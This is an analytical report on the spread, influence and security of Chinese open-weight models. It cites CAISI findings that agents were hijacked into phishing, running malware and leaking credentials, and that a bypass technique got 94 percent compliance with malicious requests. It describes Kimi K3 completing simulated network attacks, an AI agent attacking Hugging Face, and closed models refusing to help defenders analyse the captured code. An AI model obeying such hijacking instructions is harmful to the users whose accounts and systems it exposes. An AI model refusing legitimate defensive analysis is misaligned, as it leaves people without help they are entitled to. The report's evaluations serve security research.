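Making a derivative usually takes more effort than downloading a file, so it is a better sign that someone intended to use the model. But some derivatives differ little from the original. Of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives The AI Wire counts, 28,531 are conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. It also reports that 86 percent of all models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads, so many derivatives probably have few users besides their makers.

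The count includes a derivative only if its developer publishes it and names the base model, so it misses some important ones. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model, to more than a million daily users. Within hours, an outside developer found that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5 (Tunguz, 2026). Composer 2 may well have had more users than thousands of the derivatives on Hugging Face.

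### Tokens, and who gets paid for them

OpenRouter's customers sent 210 trillion tokens through it in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Of the top nine models, the six Chinese ones handled 111 trillion tokens and the three American ones handled 19 trillion. Lower-ranked models handled the other 80 trillion, so the Chinese share was at least 53 percent. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion.

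Token counts measure the volume of work, not its value or the number of users. A single coding agent can use millions of tokens in an afternoon. Developers use cheap models for large jobs that they wouldn't pay Claude's prices to run, and companies sometimes offer a new model free for a few weeks, which further inflates its count. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them, whereas a company happy with ChatGPT usually buys it from OpenAI or through a cloud provider. According to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's data exclude such purchases, along with consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines.

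The figures are quite different on Vercel, another American platform for developers. Open models from all countries handled just under a third of AI requests there in June 2026, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Heavy use also brings in less money than the token counts suggest. An OpenRouter analyst quoted by 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* says that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. If they were all 60 percent cheaper, the six Chinese models in November's top nine would have earned a little over twice as much as the three American ones. At 90 percent, they would have earned about 40 percent less, despite handling nearly six times as many tokens. Part of the money goes to the company that hosts the model, which may not be the lab that trained it. Yicai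 Global describes revenue as a weakness for the Chinese companies, because American models remain highly competitive where customers pay for high-value tasks.

### The "80 percent of startups" claim

Perhaps 16 to 24 percent of the startups seeking money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz use Chinese models, based on one partner's impression rather than a survey. The partner, Martin Casado, gave The Economist a figure of 80 percent in August 2025, but later explained that it applied only to startups building on open models, perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the total. People who argue that America already depends on Chinese models often cite the 80 percent as the share of all American startups that use them.

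American companies' use of Chinese models has grown a great deal. 许 reports that American companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. From early February 2026 the share was above 30 percent every week, with a peak of 46 percent by July. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, but a tenfold rise among the same kind of customer is hard to dismiss.

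### Use by country

Microsoft publishes the most detailed estimates of AI use by country. Its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) starts from the share of Microsoft's users who use AI tools, then adjusts for how many people have desktop computers and how much they use phones instead. Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's launch set off China's AI boom* cautions that the data lean towards desktop use and Microsoft's customers. The estimates are therefore probably least reliable where most people go online by phone, which includes much of Africa.

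Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Use was low in North America and Europe. The figures seem to describe DeepSeek's free chatbot, since Microsoft could hardly track copies of the model running on other companies' servers. Much of this use therefore has little to do with open weights, because it goes through DeepSeek's own service, which the company could switch off.

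Microsoft found the most striking growth in Africa, where use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher than in other regions. heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* puts DeepSeek's share at 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe. These are shares of a small market, since only 14.1 percent of working-age people in the Global South used AI in late 2025. If Ethiopia matched that average, DeepSeek's users would be about 2.5 percent of its working-age population.

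The Chinese telecoms company Huawei has helped DeepSeek spread there. It offers the models through its cloud, so a startup in Addis Ababa can rent access without owning a server large enough to run them. Microsoft says Huawei has also promoted DeepSeek through local partnerships and built it into telecom services. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was also the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Most of these people used DeepSeek because it was free and already on their phones, not because they chose an open model over a closed one.

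AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built version 3 on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, as the team's paper *SEA-LION* describes. For a version 4 model released in November 2025, it chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B instead. TechNode (2025) reports that Alibaba gave technical support and trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation. The model ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on a test of the region's languages.

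AI Singapore has since moved to a newer Qwen model. Its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* is built on Qwen3.6 and keeps Qwen3.6's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Singapore's National Research Foundation funds the work. Singapore moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's within a single version and has stayed with Qwen for at least one upgrade. Alibaba gave it help beyond the downloadable models, but Singapore kept control of its own data and testing and could presumably switch base models again.

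In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by 2026 and that DeepSeek would make a model available there. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, drew attention to the plan, and within a day Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei. Bloomberg News reported that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. American officials objected to the chips much more than to the model, which any Malaysian could already download.

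### From use to influence

There is good evidence that developers start from Chinese models out of habit. This would be one sign that the models are setting technical standards. Other signs would be developers building tools around the models' formats and continuing to use the models when something better came along. Hugging Face, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research, calls Qwen "part of the default workflow for developers" and counts 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, whether or not a new Qwen model had just been released. According to The AI Wire, most American open models above 100 billion parameters also start from Chinese ones.

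Wide use does not guarantee that users will stay. Llama was once the default too, but Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026, and its share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens fell from 37 percent to zero in a year. theCUBE Research concludes that "an installed base is not permanent", which applies to Alibaba as much as to Meta.

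Sales of cloud services and chips would be easier to verify, since companies publish accounts. The evidence would be foreign customers who moved to Alibaba Cloud or bought Huawei processors to run Chinese models. Zhang Weilan (2026) reports in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, published by the state-run Global Times, that Alibaba distributes Qwen to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa through its cloud, but the article gives no sales figures.

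American companies have taken some of this business. 龙 lists MiniMax, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM among the models on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft's cloud offers DeepSeek. A large global bank runs Qwen on its own premises to spend less on Claude. None of these customers needs a Chinese cloud, and Hugging Face notes that most open models are still optimised for Nvidia's chips. Chinese labs have begun to release models with explicit support for Chinese chips, which could matter later if Huawei has enough chips to export.

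Diplomatic support is harder to trace to the models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's proposals on AI governance would gain little support without them, and says that all 29 founders of WAICO, including Malaysia, are in the Global South. Showing that the models won China support would require evidence that governments using them back China on questions where they otherwise would not have. DeepSeek is popular in Russia, another founder, and in Belarus and Cuba, but these countries are poor tests because American restrictions had already pushed them towards Chinese technology, and they were on good terms with Beijing long before R1.

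The clearest political effect so far may be in the United States. Zhang Weilan reports that nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups, calling themselves the Little Tech Association, wrote to the government to oppose restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The startups were defending their own budgets, but widespread use has given Chinese models a lobby in Washington without Chinese diplomats having to organise one.

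The best evidence of goodwill would be surveys showing that people who had started using Chinese models thought better of China than similar people who had not. The available evidence is mostly about opinions of the models. DeepSeek-R1 became the most liked model on Hugging Face. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems in 2026, leading closed models refused to analyse the captured code, according to The AI Wire, so staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Engineers remember that kind of help, but it doesn't necessarily make them sympathetic to Beijing. Composer 2's users could also work with Kimi without knowing it, which makes it hard for that use to create goodwill towards China.

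### The dispute over dependence

The main objection to the claim that these models give China influence is that anyone who downloads a model can keep, alter or replace it without asking its maker. Switching can be very quick. 许 reports that the American startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, and that its chief executive told CNBC the move would save millions of dollars within months. A company that can switch this easily could also leave DeepSeek. Many companies now use several models, with software that sends difficult tasks to an expensive model and simple ones to a cheap one. For them, dropping a Chinese model may require little more than changing a setting and testing the results.

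Defenders of the thesis reply that users need more than a downloaded model. Users need newer versions, because interest in an open model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to research that Hugging Face cites. They also need hosting and chips. These needs are real, but they give China leverage only if the supplier is Chinese and hard to replace. Amazon can host the models, and Nvidia can supply the chips, at least to customers the US government allows to buy them.

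Chinese labs are in a stronger position on updates. The best American open model trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days, according to Raschka's December figures. If Chinese labs stopped publishing new models, their users could keep the ones they had and, at the recent pace, wait about that long for American open models to catch up. The wait would probably be longer, because many large American open models are built on Chinese ones and their makers would lose those updates too.

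A three-month delay would inconvenience Lindy or the global bank, but it would hardly be a reason to defer to Beijing. An African ministry that rented DeepSeek from Huawei's cloud, over a network Huawei had built, would be more exposed because it could replace the model fairly easily but would still depend on Huawei for the cloud and the network.

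## What are the security objections, and how have other governments responded?

Critics of Chinese open models make four main objections: the weights carry Beijing's political line, the models are easy to turn against their users, nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release, and the labs copied American models to make them. People often confuse these objections with the worry that user data goes to China. That worry mostly concerns the Chinese apps, since a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends no data to DeepSeek. The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat" partly because its app sends data to China.

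| Risk | Weights on the user's own machines | Service hosted in China |
|---|---|---|
| Provider can read what users type | No | Yes |
| Political slant from training | Yes | Yes, and the provider can add a filter |
| Model obeys malicious instructions | Yes, unless the user adds protections | Yes, unless the provider adds them |
| Developer can correct or withdraw the model | No | Yes |

An American cloud company that hosts a Chinese model falls in between. It can see its customers' data, but the Chinese developer can't.

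### Political control in the weights

Chinese regulators test the political content of chatbots before the public may use them, so labs train their models to give acceptable answers. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, examines how far the models still give those answers when used abroad. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the study.

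They questioned models from ten companies in several languages, including models that foreign developers had built on Chinese weights. They ran most of the models outside the developers' own websites, which add more filtering. They asked each question in a new chat, and asked it three times if the first answer was unclear. They looked for what they call hard propaganda, meaning official slogans and flat statements of the government's position, and for soft propaganda, such as a long list of China's achievements with the criticism confined to one heading.

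None of the ten companies' models was completely free of censorship or propaganda. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre but followed the Party line on human rights in Tibet. The newer Qwen3 refused some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Its English answers aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from Amnesty International.

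Further training reduced the slant but never removed it entirely. Abeja, a Japanese company, built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, the model once replied that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims built on DeepSeek's V3, gave a balanced English answer about Taiwan's history. When the researchers added a stray apostrophe to the question, it answered that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

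Colville and colleagues think the cost of retraining is the likely reason. A more thorough effort might do better. They found almost no slant in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and some of the strongest slant in R1-0528, although DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Much of the slant therefore seems to come from the later stages of training, which an outside developer can repeat with different data.

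The study shows that the slant exists, but not how often an ordinary user would meet it, because the researchers chose subjects where they expected to find it. In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used a larger set of questions and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Colville and colleagues had found the downloadable version of the same model close to the Chinese government's line in English. The two results are compatible if the model is mostly neutral in English but slanted on a few subjects, such as Xinjiang and Taiwan.

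A programmer who uses Kimi to fix code may never see any of this. A school or newspaper that builds a general chatbot on it has more reason to worry, particularly if nobody there knows enough about China to spot a slanted answer. Connecting the model to the web can help. The online version of Kimi based some answers on sources such as Human Rights Watch and the US Department of Homeland Security, though Moonshot's filter cut off other answers halfway.

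Some of these models also reflect the views of governments other than Beijing. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5 that would not discuss abuses in prisons the Emirates ran in Yemen. Open weights make it cheap for any government to have a chatbot that reflects its views.

### Weak safeguards

CAISI published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and ran separate security tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.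 When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes uncensored versions of open models, replied that the government had turned ordinary weaknesses into a security scare, since CAISI had not found a back door or spyware in the weights. That is a fair response to claims that the models are Chinese spying tools, but it does less to address the risk that a company's AI agent could email its passwords to a stranger. Openness alone does not explain the difference between the Chinese and American models, because the American ones included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight.

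CAISI's later work makes it harder to dismiss the agency as a promoter of American AI. In 2025 it found that an American model did comparable work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. That evaluation did not cover hijacking, so the twelvefold figure describes DeepSeek's 2025 models.

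A company can add its own protections to a downloaded model, for example by requiring a person to approve each payment or email. But it has to know it needs them, and a startup that chose DeepSeek to save money may not pay for security.

### Misuse of weights that nobody can recall

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can block users or switch it off. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which it could do neither. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested the model's hacking ability in the days between.

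*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi was well behind the best American models but ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model at hacking.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 11 steps | 28.5 steps |
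| Most severe kind of exploit achieved, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

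Moonshot took more care with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, and a lab can't remove that without ruining the product. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

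Old models also pose security risks. Colville and colleagues easily got dangerous information out of Qwen2.5 in English. Alibaba seems to have fixed many of these weaknesses in Qwen3, but people can still download Qwen2.5, and its second most popular derivative is a version with the safeguards removed.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the most significant risks of Chinese models come from the political system behind them, though it acknowledges that any capable model without adequate safeguards carries some risk (CNAS, 2026). Misuse is hard to fit into that argument, because a criminal gets the same help from an American open model of equal ability, and closed models can do damage too. The Decoder reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models.

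### Copying by distillation

American companies and officials say that Chinese labs caught up partly by training on the outputs of closed American models. If they are right, the labs depend on the rivals they are trying to displace, though this doesn't endanger someone who downloads Kimi.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accepts that distillation is a normal way for labs to make smaller versions of their own models, but objects to rivals doing it secretly and against the company's terms of service. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the company told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had held nearly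 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April.

By September Anthropic's figures were much larger. The table lists them as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and adds a daily rate, because Anthropic monitored each lab for a different length of time.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
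| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The same month, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

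The companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three labs accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its article, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times a day after the June accusation became public. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". After American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and added that distillation is common in both countries.

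Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells the model that it says others are copying, but it has published specific numbers that the labs have not rebutted. The numbers show large-scale use of Claude, but not how much of Kimi's or Qwen's ability came from it. The agencies' word "core" is stronger than any published measurement supports.

A better test of whether the labs depend on Claude may be under way. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the labs do depend on Claude, and can't get enough data from other American models, the models they train from now on should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out three weeks after that announcement, which is too soon to show whether this is happening.

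### America's own open models

The White House promoted open-weight models before it began treating Chinese ones as a threat. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that America needed leading open models of its own. The plan let each developer decide whether to release its weights, and promised mainly to help startups and academics get computing power. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the DeepSeek tests.

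OpenAI released gpt-oss within two weeks, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family and has a commercial reason to, since people who run their own models need chips. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has released an open model called Inkling.

Nathan Lambert thought scattered releases would not be enough, so in August 2025 he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), calling for an American lab with at least 10,000 advanced chips devoted to open models. Gpt-oss and Nemotron have since proved popular for their size, but the best American open model still trailed Kimi by almost three months in December 2026. A subsidy could probably close that gap, though persuading a company to keep giving away a model it could sell is harder, as Alibaba's behaviour with Qwen4-Max suggests.

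### Bans and blacklists

Governments began by banning DeepSeek from their own offices. Taiwan told its agencies to stop using it in January 2025, and Australia ordered it off government devices a few days later. Both cited security, and the risk that data would reach China is a good reason to keep civil servants off the app. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 goes further and requires the Pentagon to remove AI that DeepSeek or its parent High-Flyer developed, wording that covers downloaded weights as well as the app.

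Japan has been more relaxed. Its economy ministry gave Abeja 100 million yen (about $647,000) to develop small models that work offline in factories and offices, and Abeja built them on Qwen. Japan is an American ally and has a territorial dispute with China. Colville and colleagues found that Abeja's model gave answers that favored China in that dispute when the question included the Chinese name for the islands. This hardly matters for a machine on a factory floor, but it would matter a good deal if the ministry put the same model in a classroom.

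The US government has debated broader measures without settling on one. In June 2026 it was preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but it held back. Lawfare attributes this to the wider trade relationship with China. The list would have been a poor tool against open weights anyway, because it restricts what Americans may supply to a company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and has since published some of the world's most popular open models.

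The US had not imposed a general ban on Chinese models by December 2026. In late November, the American company OpenRouter was still openly passing its customers' requests to them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In the strongest American action that year, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American company, on 12 June that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

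The government later lifted the order, but foreign customers had seen that Washington could cut off their access to a model overnight with a letter. A French hospital with software built on Fable 5 would have lost access through no fault of its own, while one running Kimi on its own servers would have been unaffected. Andrew Ng says this episode turned many governments towards open weights.

The order is a reason to choose open-weight models, which users can keep, whether or not they are Chinese. A hospital that used Kimi through Moonshot's API could lose it just as quickly, although China's draft export rules do not currently restrict API access. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese labs gained most from the scare.

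### What a ban could reach

To enforce a ban on Chinese weights, a government would have to find the copies already on private machines. Many of the licences don't require developers to say which model a product came from. Colville and colleagues describe how a developer could retrain and rename DeepSeek, after which a European company might put it into public service without mentioning DeepSeek. Cursor's use of Kimi became known only because an outsider spotted it. The government would also have to decide whether an American model trained from Qwen counts as Chinese. If it does, the ban would cover several of America's largest open models.

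Governments can control the use of large models more easily than small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Holding it would take ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, so most users rent it from cloud companies, which a government can give orders to. A government could also give orders to Hugging Face and the app stores. None of these orders would stop people from running a version of Qwen that fits on a laptop.

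Requiring disclosure may be more practical than banning the models. Colville and colleagues want the European Union to make companies name the model underneath their product, so that a school or ministry can decide for itself whether to use it. They also point out that the EU's AI Act discourages retraining that might remove a model's political slant, because a company that substantially retrains a model takes on the heavier legal duties of a provider.

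Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and the useful chokepoints come before a lab publishes anything. The lab needs chips, which it may own or rent abroad. If Anthropic is right, it also needs the outputs of American models. The Remote Access Security Act, which was in committee when Fortune wrote about it in June, would restrict foreign access to American technology through the cloud when that access posed a serious risk to national security. The act could slow the training of Kimi's successors, though Chinese labs would still have whatever chips they own at home.
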